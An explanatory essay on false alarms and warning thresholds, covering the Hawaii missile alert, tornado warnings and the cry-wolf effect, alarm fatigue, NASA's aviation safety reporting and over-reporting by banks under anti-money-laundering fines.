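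Whether Petrov should have confirmed the alarm depends partly on how his superiors would have responded. Suppose that reporting a real attack would save a million lives through precautions such as sheltering people, whether or not the leaders launched. If they were certain to launch on his word, a false report would cause 100 million deaths, and he should have confirmed the alarm only if he was at least about 98 percent sure it was real. If there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would launch, a false report would cause 100,000 deaths on average, and the threshold would fall to about 9 percent. If five missiles and an unreliable satellite made the probability of a real attack lower than 9 percent, Petrov was right in both cases.

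He could also give his superiors the evidence along with his doubts, and he seems to have done roughly that. Accounts differ on whether he told them at once, but in several he telephoned to report a false alarm. An officer who says that the screen shows five missiles and that the system is probably faulty informs leaders better than one who only confirms the alarm or says nothing.

### The Hawaii alert

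At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. It told people to take shelter and ended with "This is not a drill". Many Americans feared a North Korean missile test or attack at the time. Hawaii's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

The alert came from a drill. A supervisor at the agency, pretending to call from the US Pacific Command, played a recorded message to the officers who had just come on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise", but it also contained "This is not a drill". One officer later said he had not heard "exercise" and had believed the attack was real, though his colleagues understood it was a drill. He chose the live alert from a menu on his computer and clicked to confirm it.

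The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the American alert system, blamed both human error and inadequate safeguards. The software listed test alerts and live alerts in the same menu and showed the same confirmation prompt before sending either. One officer could send a live alert without anyone else's approval. The supervisor of the incoming shift had misunderstood who was taking part in the drill, so he was not supervising it.

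The agency learned from the Pacific Command within about three minutes that there was no missile. But it had no correction ready to send, so its staff had to write one and work out whether they needed federal permission to use the system. They posted a denial on social media after 13 minutes, but it reached far fewer people than the alert had.

Many people spent those minutes hiding in bathrooms or saying goodbye to their families, while others took little notice. In an e-mail quoted in the National Security Archive's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert*, Andrew Singer of the Pacific Command wrote that most of his yoga class ran out, but most people in town went on getting their coffee. The e-mails also describe confusion at military bases.

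A public warning like this one should have a much lower threshold than a missile launch, because people can leave shelter once they learn the alarm was false. A false warning does more harm the longer people believe it. If the harm is proportional to that time, a correction after three minutes would have avoided more than 90 percent of it. Prompt correction therefore makes it reasonable to warn on weaker evidence.

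### What dismissing one officer could repair

The state dismissed the officer later that month, and the head of the agency resigned. A state investigation found that the officer had mistaken drills for real events at least twice before. If so, there was good reason to remove him, and the agency arguably should have done it sooner. The officer insisted he had been completely sure the attack was real. Someone who believes that should send the alert, so it is fair to criticize how he came to believe it, but not his decision to warn.

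Dismissing him could not fix the recording, the menu or the confirmation question, or supply the missing correction. If a successor had made the same mistake, the public would have waited just as long for a correction. The dismissal may also have given other officers a reason to hesitate over a real warning. The state had told residents to expect only 12 to 15 minutes to find shelter, so an officer who hesitated for five minutes would use up at least a third of that time.

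The agency's other changes dealt with these problems more directly. It prepared a correction that staff could send quickly, and it required a second officer to approve every alert. But if both officers have heard the same confusing recording, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. Calling the Pacific Command back would be a better check, because the Command has access to the missile-warning sensors. On the morning of the alert, such a call could have settled the question within a few minutes, though in a real attack people would have that much less time to find shelter.

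## Tornado warnings and what repeated false alarms do to those who must respond

Researchers have used records of tornado warnings to look for a cry-wolf effect, meaning a weaker response to later alarms because earlier ones were false. A single false alarm, such as Hawaii's missile alert or Israel's mobilisation in the spring of 1973, cannot show this effect. The American National Weather Service issued about 3,500 tornado warnings a year between 1996 and 2004, and roughly three quarters were false. The service also records whether a tornado followed each warning.

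### How forecasters keep score

The service judges its warnings mainly by three measures. Lead time is the number of minutes between a warning and the start of the tornado. The other two come from the table of hits, misses and false alarms, as Trainor, Nagele and colleagues explain in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015):

probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses)

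false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are wrong, or one minus precision, whereas the false-alarm rate on a ROC curve is the share of harmless situations that set off an alarm. Most thunderstorms produce no tornado, so a forecaster who warns for only a very small share of harmless storms can still have a false alarm ratio of 75 percent.

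The service counts a warning as false if no tornado forms, if nobody can confirm one, or if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or period. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues argue in *False alarms and close calls* (2007) that accuracy is a matter of degree and that many official false alarms are close calls. A family that sees a tornado pass through the next village may well trust the forecasters more afterwards, even though the service records their warning as false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that turned out differently. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them accused the forecasters of lying.

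On 27 April 2011, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama, some of whom had received long notice. James Spann, a television forecaster there, has no doubt that the high false alarm ratio killed people. In Joplin, Missouri, which another tornado devastated that spring, the weather service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. Forecasters then began to wait for stronger evidence before warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, which gives these national figures:

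| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 75% | 58% |
| False alarm ratio | 73% | 70% |
| Average lead time | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |

Harold Brooks, a scientist at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, told the newspaper that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings but that their skill had not changed. They had moved along the ROC curve, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

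A drop of three points in the ratio looks like a poor return for so many more missed tornadoes, but the ratio hides a larger change in the number of false alarms. At the 2011 rates, 1,000 tornadoes would come with about 750 correct warnings and 2,030 false ones. At the 2015 rates, there would be 580 correct warnings and 1,350 false ones. Forecasters had therefore given up 170 correct warnings to avoid about 680 false ones. (This is only a rough comparison, since one warning can cover several tornadoes and 2011 was an exceptional year.)

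The warnings that forecasters stopped issuing had been right about one time in five. By the warning-threshold formula, dropping them was correct only if missing a tornado is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of the weakest tornadoes, which often hit only fields and are the hardest to detect. For stronger tornadoes, the case for the new policy depends on the cry-wolf effect.

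In the 1990s, the National Weather Service installed Doppler radar, which gave forecasters better evidence and let them warn of more tornadoes without a higher share of false alarms. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, report that the new radars raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35 to 60 percent, while the false alarm ratio fell from 79 to 76 percent. They estimate that expected deaths fell by 45 percent.

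### Whether false alarms cost lives

The same two economists, Simmons and Sutter, made the best-known estimate of the cry-wolf effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used the variation in the false alarm ratio across the United States. If false alarms make people complacent, a tornado should kill and injure more people where the recent ratio has been high than an otherwise similar tornado would where it has been low. They tested this on deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

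Their related work on the same years covers almost 21,000 tornadoes and combines the national tornado archive with warning records and census data. It adjusts for each tornado's strength, the hour and month, the lead time and the share of people living in mobile homes, among other things.

They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the local false alarm ratio increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent, depending on how they defined the local area and the period. Tornadoes killed about 59 Americans a year between 1996 and 2006, so if the ratio rose that much everywhere, 7 to 17 more people would die each year.

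People often cite this result in favour of the change after 2011, and Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit. But Simmons and Sutter also found that longer lead times saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. They concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by giving up some detection for a lower false alarm ratio, or by accepting a higher ratio for better detection.

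Casualty records do not show whether anyone ignored a warning, so something else about places with many false alarms might make their tornadoes deadlier. For example, where hills or trees block the view, spotters may fail to confirm some real tornadoes, which then count as false alarms, and residents may have less chance to see one coming.

Another result from Sutter and Simmons shows that this worry is real. Warnings of up to 15 minutes were associated with fewer deaths than no warning at all, but warnings of 16 to 20 minutes were associated with 57 percent more. Early warnings presumably don't cause deaths, but the most dangerous storms may also be the easiest to see coming, and the regression may not fully account for how dangerous they are. Just 41 tornadoes also account for half of the deaths, so a few unusual storms could shift the estimate.

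Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken shelter. The estimate implies that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. However, only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and the simple correlations were weak.

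These people did not seem to know that they had received so many false alarms. When asked how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio in most of their counties was above 50 percent. Their answers did not predict whether they took shelter. A cry-wolf effect might still work through habit, or through neighbours who no longer react, but something else about these counties may also explain both the ratio and the behaviour.

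Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. In four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. On average, respondents guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87 percent. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44 percent said they would be more critical of the next warning, but 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. What people say they will do is weak evidence of how they will act, but it suggests that many do not resent a false alarm. When a warning proved false, respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude.

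### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which counties the researchers studied. Almost every county in the survey by Lim and colleagues had a very high false alarm ratio, and about 30 percent of the participants lived where every warning in five years had been false. If complacency sets in at 60 or 70 percent, a study that mostly compares counties at 80 percent with counties at 100 percent will not detect it. A county also received only about 13 warnings in those five years, so one tornado more or less could change its ratio considerably.

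These problems cannot fully explain the disagreement. Both estimates from the south-eastern surveys pointed slightly in the opposite direction, and a rough calculation of their margins of error rules out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found. The questions also differed. The earlier survey asked about a particular recent event and separated sheltering from looking for more information. The later one asked people to recall a past warning and counted collecting supplies as action.

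If close calls strengthen people's trust and other official false alarms weaken it, a ratio that counts them all alike will predict behaviour poorly. Lim and colleagues also cite work by Ripberger and others in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the weather service. Forecasters who raise their threshold for warning to regain the public's trust may therefore lose some of it again by missing more tornadoes.

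On this evidence, false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings in some places, but by much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms, whereas many Americans still take shelter even though three in four tornado warnings are false.

### What a false alarm costs when people obey it

A false alarm is also expensive when people do respond. Sutter and Simmons calculate that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, and value that time at about $3 billion. They estimate that this was nearly two thirds of the total annual cost of tornadoes and several times the cost of the deaths and injuries. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* gives a separate estimate of $2.7 billion for the same hours.

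Both figures overstate what people actually gave up, because they count everyone in a warned county as losing the whole period. But they show why the area of a warning matters. The service then warned whole counties, which had an average of 98,000 inhabitants, and later began to warn only the area in a storm's path. If forecasters can tell where the storm is going, halving the number of people in the warned area halves the time lost to a false alarm without making forecasters slower to warn.

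The fear that false alarms cause is harder to measure in money. Nautilus reports that a warning siren in the American town of Carnation went off falsely eight times in four years. The first time, a crew working on the system set it off by accident. It blared for more than 40 minutes, and one resident believed she was about to die. The repeated alarms left people anxious rather than complacent. The first alarm, at least, did not come from a judgement about weak evidence, so nobody could defend it as the result of a sensible threshold for issuing warnings.

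### The best threshold when people stop listening

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) works out what happens to the warning threshold if false alarms make people less willing to respond. It starts with a version of the fable in which six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total, by running to the hillside, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each does $600 of damage. If running out always saves the sheep, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 60/600, or 10 percent.

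That threshold assumes that the villagers always come. Roulston and Smith instead let the share who respond depend on the threshold. In their simplest version the two are equal, so if the boy warns at 10 percent, only 10 percent of the villagers respond, and if he waits until he is certain, they all do. They also assume that every probability between 0 and 100 percent comes up equally often. With c as the cost of responding divided by the loss from an unopposed wolf, the threshold with the lowest average cost is

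p* = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3

For c = 0.1, this gives about 59 percent, nearly six times the simple threshold. The table shows the average daily cost as a percentage of the loss from one wolf. Without warnings, the average cost would be 50 percent.

| Threshold for warning | False alarm ratio | Cost if everyone always responds | Cost if response falls with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 9.5% | 46% |
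| 59% | 21% | 21% | 33% |

If everyone responds, the higher threshold more than doubles the losses, because the boy stays silent about many real wolves. But the low threshold is almost useless if response falls as the model assumes, and he would do better to stay silent about a 50 percent chance of a wolf so that more people come when he is surer.

Even with a threshold of 59 percent, the village is much worse off than it would be if the villagers understood why so many alarms are false. So explaining the false alarms may help more than avoiding them.

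The answer depends heavily on the curve relating false alarms to response, which Roulston and Smith assumed and did not measure. They admit that the real relation is poorly understood. They also tried a more realistic version in which high probabilities are rare, as they are for severe weather. When people there were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut the average cost by less than 5 percent, because forecasters were hardly ever sure enough to persuade anyone.

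When they wrote, the British Met Office required a probability of 60 percent before issuing early warnings of severe weather. They suggest that the cry-wolf effect could justify that threshold only if the public were very intolerant of false alarms. On their curve for such a public, only about one person in five would respond even to a warning issued at 60 percent. The tornado surveys give no sign that the public is that intolerant.

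The same reasoning applies to the change in American tornado warnings. At the 2011 rates, forecasters warned of 750 tornadoes in every 1,000. If half the people in danger took shelter, the benefit would equal full protection from 375 tornadoes. At the 2015 rates, forecasters warned of only 580, so the share taking shelter would have to rise from 50 to 65 percent to give the same protection. But the false alarm ratio had fallen by only three percentage points, and even the strongest effect in the surveys, found by Trainor and colleagues, would raise the share only to about 54 percent, equal to full protection from about 310 tornadoes.

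This calculation treats all tornadoes as equally dangerous, but 98 percent of them kill nobody. If nearly all the additional tornadoes missed were weak, the new policy may have caused few deaths and spared people many disruptions. That would be a reasonable defence of the policy, but it differs from the claim that reducing false alarms makes people more likely to heed warnings.

### People who deal with alarms all day

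A resident of a tornado-prone county may hear a few warnings a year. Security analysts, nurses, guards and the staff who review alerts about AI agents can face hundreds of alarms a month, and their job is often to decide which are real.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect the work of security analysts. At the University of North Carolina Wilmington, 52 volunteers, many of them computing students, played junior analysts. Each reviewed 50 alarms about accounts that had been logged into from two distant cities within a short time. They decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it as harmless, for example because the user was on a private network that disguised their location. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86 percent for the other. The volunteers did not know which group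 they were in and received no feedback on their decisions.

Both groups caught most of the real attacks, with medians of 83 and 86 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with more false alarms took about 40 percent longer, and typically 33 percent of the alarms it escalated were real, compared with 80 percent for the other group.

The second group's lower base rate of real attacks is enough to explain its lower precision, which the paper treats as a sign that false alarms had made the analysts less accurate. Judging by the first group's averages, its members escalated about 78 percent of the real attacks and 28 percent of the false alarms. At those rates, an analyst given the second group's 7 attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about 5 attacks and 12 false alarms, a precision of 31 percent. Both groups made the right decision about three quarters of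 the time.

The extra time is therefore the clearest effect of the false alarms. The experiment lasted no more than an hour, which is too short to show much about fatigue, and seven real attacks are too few to reveal a moderate fall in detection. In another study that the paper cites, people were more likely to miss fraudulent e-mails when 99 percent of the messages were harmless.

Earlier laboratory experiments, which the paper also reviews, found that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. If they hear that it is right 25 percent of the time, they respond to about a quarter of its alarms. This is a bad policy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If the warning threshold is 1 percent, people should respond every time to an alarm that is right 25 percent of the time. When people have no way to check an alarm, they tend to respond to all of its alarms or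 none.

Hospital staff use the term alarm fatigue for growing used to monitors that sound constantly. Dillon and colleagues describe how a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in January 2010. His heart rate fell over about 20 minutes while the central station beeped and hallway signs displayed a warning. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the signs. Someone had also turned off a separate bedside alarm the night before, but investigators gave more weight to the nurses' having grown used to the alarms that did sound. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the gas alarm system had been partly disabled for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew at night.

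The break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site fits the same pattern. Three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, wanted only to splash the uranium store with blood. Guards ignored an alarm because false ones were so common, and officers inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall but took them for maintenance workers.

At a site that stores uranium for nuclear weapons, a guard who dismisses every alarm will almost always be right. Suppose there are 300 false alarms a month and one real intrusion every ten years, or 36,000 false alarms for each real one. If each check takes ten minutes, checking every alarm would still take only about 600 hours a year, roughly a third of one guard's working time, which such a site can surely spare.

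## Aviation reports and bank reports: two systems with opposite incentives

Unlike fence alarms, people who file reports respond to rewards and penalties. In the United States, pilots can escape punishment for a mistake by reporting it, while banks can pay enormous fines for failing to report a suspicious customer. Both rules produce huge numbers of reports, most of which lead to nothing. This seems to have done little harm in aviation, but officials have complained for twenty years that the volume of bank reports gets in the way of finding criminals.

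### Confessing to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

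The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded by setting up a reporting programme. Pilots might hesitate to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays for most of it. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake, including their own.

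The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules for handling aviation reports. Each form has a strip that identifies the person reporting, so an analyst can telephone with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroys the original. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

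The FAA may still learn about a mistake from another source, such as a controller. The stamped strip then becomes useful, because it proves that the pilot reported the mistake. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if

- the pilot broke the rule by accident, not deliberately;
- the case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
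- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the mistake, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

Confidentiality has limits too. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.

A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has about as low a private threshold for reporting as possible. Reporting takes a few minutes and is worthwhile even if the hazard turns out to be trivial, because the strip works like insurance. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) says that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. NASA encourages them with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!"

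NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether the reports are true. When analysts see a hazard that should be investigated, they send an alert to the organisation responsible. They have sent about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports.

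Many of the resulting fixes are small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The FAA began correcting a chart that differed from the one its controllers were using. But the misunderstanding that caused Flight 514 to crash would also have seemed minor to anyone who read about it six weeks earlier.

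### Abandoned landings

Airlines have tried to remove the penalty for caution in the cockpit as well. By a set height, commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, an aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, pilots call the approach unstable, and the rules require them to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. A go-around burns fuel and makes passengers late, so many airlines promise not to blame any pilot for one. Most go-arounds are false alarms, in that the aircraft would probably have landed safely.

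The promise has not been enough. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reported in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that 3 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in about 97 percent of those cases. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 3,500 would be unstable, and crews would abandon only about 105 of them.

Fear of blame can hardly explain why pilots continue unstable approaches at airlines that have promised not to blame anyone. Pilots also have more reason than most people to avoid missing a real danger, since they are on board. They seem to continue mainly because they think they can handle the approach, and they are nearly always right. Each safe landing makes the next unstable approach look more normal, just as each safe shuttle return made the O-ring problems look more normal. Managers also seldom object when a crew breaks the rule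 and lands without trouble.

The rule may be too strict. The foundation found that going around has its own risks: about one in ten reported go-arounds had a potentially hazardous result, such as an aircraft exceeding its limits or running low on fuel. The foundation suggested criteria that crews would find more realistic. A no-blame policy can reduce the personal penalty for a false alarm, but it won't persuade pilots to go around if they see no danger.

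### More reports or more danger

Amy Edmondson, who later studied employees' silence with James Detert, surveyed the staff of eight hospital units about their leaders and teamwork for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Medical researchers had separately counted drug errors in the same units, using patients' charts and what staff told them. Edmondson expected fewer errors in the better-led units, but the researchers had counted more there.

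An assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey answers then observed the units and interviewed the staff. People talked openly about mistakes in the units with high counts but were afraid to in those with low counts. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. The sample was small, at eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them, but the explanation fits what the assistant saw.

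The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. If one hospital ward reports 90 percent of its 20 errors and another reports a quarter of its 40, the first has 18 on record and the second has 10, so the second looks safer despite having twice as many errors. A manager who rewards low counts will reward the second ward, and staff on the first will learn to report less.

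For the same reason, a rise or fall in aviation reports is hard to interpret. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed a surge of reports in 2023 as a good sign. NASA compared 2023 with 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. By its own figures, the 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 2019 total of 107,879, so most of the surge probably came from people flying again.

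A drop in reports is equally ambiguous. In The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026), a safety office for US Air Force transport crews expected 543 reports in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 688 the year before, and treated the drop as a concern. Reports from charter and business operators also fell in 2025. Their safety foundation listed better flying, better training and the time of year among the possible reasons, but cautioned that employees might have stopped taking part. The trade publication AIN (2025) thought lower participation was the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

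To tell whether fewer reports mean fewer problems, an organisation needs a measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Airlines have one for unstable approaches, because aircraft record their own speed and height. If pilots report fewer unstable approaches but the recorders show as many as before, the drop reflects less reporting rather than safer flying.

### Fines for silence

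American banks have to report any cash transaction above $10,000, so criminals split large sums into smaller deposits. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything that looks to them like money laundering, which mostly means moving money to hide that it came from crime. The rules leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals cannot learn exactly what to avoid. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which makes them available to investigators.

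The economist Előd Takáts points out in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that the authorities can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be criminal, but do not fine it for reporting an innocent customer. The law also protects the bank if the customer sues. Riggs Bank paid $25 million in 2004 and AmSouth Bank $50 million. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering, including its failure to report suspicious transactions.

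Officially, then, a false alarm takes up only the time a bank needs to write the report, which FinCEN estimated at between half an hour and three hours when Takáts wrote. The customer may lose more. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, and most customers who are wrongly reported have fewer political connections than he did.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Nobody publishes a good figure for the share that helps an investigation. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. This understates their use, because an investigator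 can look up a report without contacting the bank. The institute also has an interest in showing that the work is wasted. Even so, the survey suggests that most reports have no visible effect.

### How more reports can say less

Takáts built a mathematical model of the problem. A single transaction, with a small chance of being money laundering, passes through a bank. The bank can pay to examine whether it looks suspicious or ordinary, though appearances are sometimes wrong. The bank decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether there is a report, not what the bank saw, and decides how hard to investigate. If it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

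As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 out of 10,000 transactions involve laundering, and the bank's impression is right 90 percent of the time. Then 1,080 transactions look suspicious, and 90 of them (8.3 percent) involve laundering. The other 8,920 look ordinary, and 10 of them (0.11 percent) involve laundering.

If the bank reports only what looks suspicious, the government can concentrate on those cases. In the model, its best level of effort on a transaction is proportional to the probability of laundering. If this gives it a 50 percent chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transaction, its chance with an unreported one is only 0.67 percent. It catches about 45 of the 100 launderers, nearly all through reports.

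The bank, however, cares about its own costs. Let p be the probability that a transaction is laundering, c the cost of filing a report, F the fine, and I the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction. Filing pays when c is less than the expected fine, p × I × F, or in other words when

**p > c / (I × F)**

This is the private threshold again, with the expected fine for missing a launderer, I × F, in place of the penalty for silence. The bank pays c whether or not its suspicion proves correct. A higher fine lowers the threshold, and once the threshold falls below 0.11 percent, the bank reports every transaction, including those that look ordinary. The government then learns nothing from a report. It has to treat every transaction as having the same 1 percent chance of being laundering, and can put only enough effort into each for a 6 percent chance of uncovering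 the truth.

If a report costs $50 and examining a transaction costs $1, the model gives these results:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 10,000 transactions | Launderers caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $12,000 | Examines nothing | 0 | 6 |
| About $106,000 to $6.6 million | Reports what looks suspicious | 1,080 | 45 |
| Above about $6.6 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 6 |

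(Between $12,000 and $106,000 there is no stable outcome in which both sides stick to one course of action. The fine is enough to make the bank start examining transactions, but the government then pays less attention to the unreported ones, and the fine loses its force.)

A bank that reports everything provides no more information than one that reports nothing, but it has spent $510,000 on reporting. Takáts therefore considers very high fines worse than no fines.

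Takáts also reaches the odd conclusion that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by half, the government puts 50% more effort into investigating every transaction, including unreported ones. Not reporting then becomes riskier for the bank, even if the fine stays the same. The highest fine that still produces useful reports drops from $6.6 million to $4.4 million, so a fine of $5 million, which used to work, now makes the bank report everything. Takáts thought that the Patriot Act, which increased the fines after the attacks of September 2001, may have been a mistake of this kind.

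His remedies are lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. A fee of $50 would double the cost of filing and so double the highest workable fine, to $13.3 million. The reason for the fee is that each needless report makes all the others less useful, and the bank that files it currently bears none of that harm. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without removing the incentive.

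The model overstates the problem in some respects. Real reports describe what the bank saw, so a reader can tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Investigators who already have a suspect can search for the name, so reports about other people hardly get in their way. The harm is greatest when investigators use the reports to find new suspects. Banks also don't report every alert; those in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reported about one in 25.

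### Whether banks really cry wolf

Takáts found American figures that fit his theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks seemed to think they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not they suspected anything.

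The complaint is better evidence for the theory than the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutions began to fall before the Patriot Act and before FinCEN had imposed any of these fines, although a broader measure of penalties had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have turned to other crimes, especially after September 2001. The theory also depends on the amount of laundering having stayed about the same, and the only support for that is estimates of an activity that people try hard to hide.

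Two studies of Italy reach different conclusions. One, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), compared the reports banks filed before and after inspections with those filed by other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with action. The increase was not confined to low-quality reports, so pressure on banks to report can bring in real information.

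Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to use their own judgement about risk instead of fixed criteria. The change was supposed to reduce false alarms, but the researchers concluded that false alarms had probably increased and missed cases had decreased. They inferred the decrease in missed cases from a model, because nobody can count undiscovered laundering. The two studies are compatible, because banks that lower their threshold send in more good reports as well as more bad ones.

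Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also argue that over-reporting weakens deterrence, a harm that Takáts leaves out. People are deterred from crime by the difference between what happens to the guilty and what happens to the innocent. If banks report 90 percent of launderers and 10 percent of honest customers, laundering raises a person's chance of being reported by 80 percentage points. If banks report everybody, laundering doesn't change that chance, so the risk of a report gives customers no reason to stay honest.

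The outcome also varies by country. In earlier work, Unger and van Waarden found that bank reports became fewer and better in the Netherlands but more numerous and worse in the United States. Stricter reporting duties therefore do not always overwhelm investigators. Much seems to depend on whether banks expect the regulator to punish an honest misjudgement.

### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

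In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to discourage needless reports. The Treasury official John Hurley said that reports should help law enforcement rather than "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN, 2025). Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank does not have to report a transaction merely because it is close to $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect a crime.

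The guidance also told banks that they need not write down why they decided against filing a report. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, this reversed what regulators had long encouraged. Not filing now takes less work, which in Takáts's model should reduce the number of pointless reports. But the change may not reassure a cautious bank, because if a customer later turns out to be a criminal, a short note made at the time is the bank's best defence against outcome bias.

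A larger reform followed in April 2026, when FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' programmes against money laundering. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measured success by the volume of procedures and reports. Under the proposal, programmes would be judged by whether they work. FinCEN also accepted that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). If examiners take that seriously, missing a single illicit transaction will be less dangerous to a bank, and the bank will have less reason to report a customer just in case.

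However, the proposal does not change the duty to file suspicious activity reports, and Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) argues that its effect will depend largely on how supervisors apply it. On 10 September 2026, banks were still waiting for a final rule, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026).

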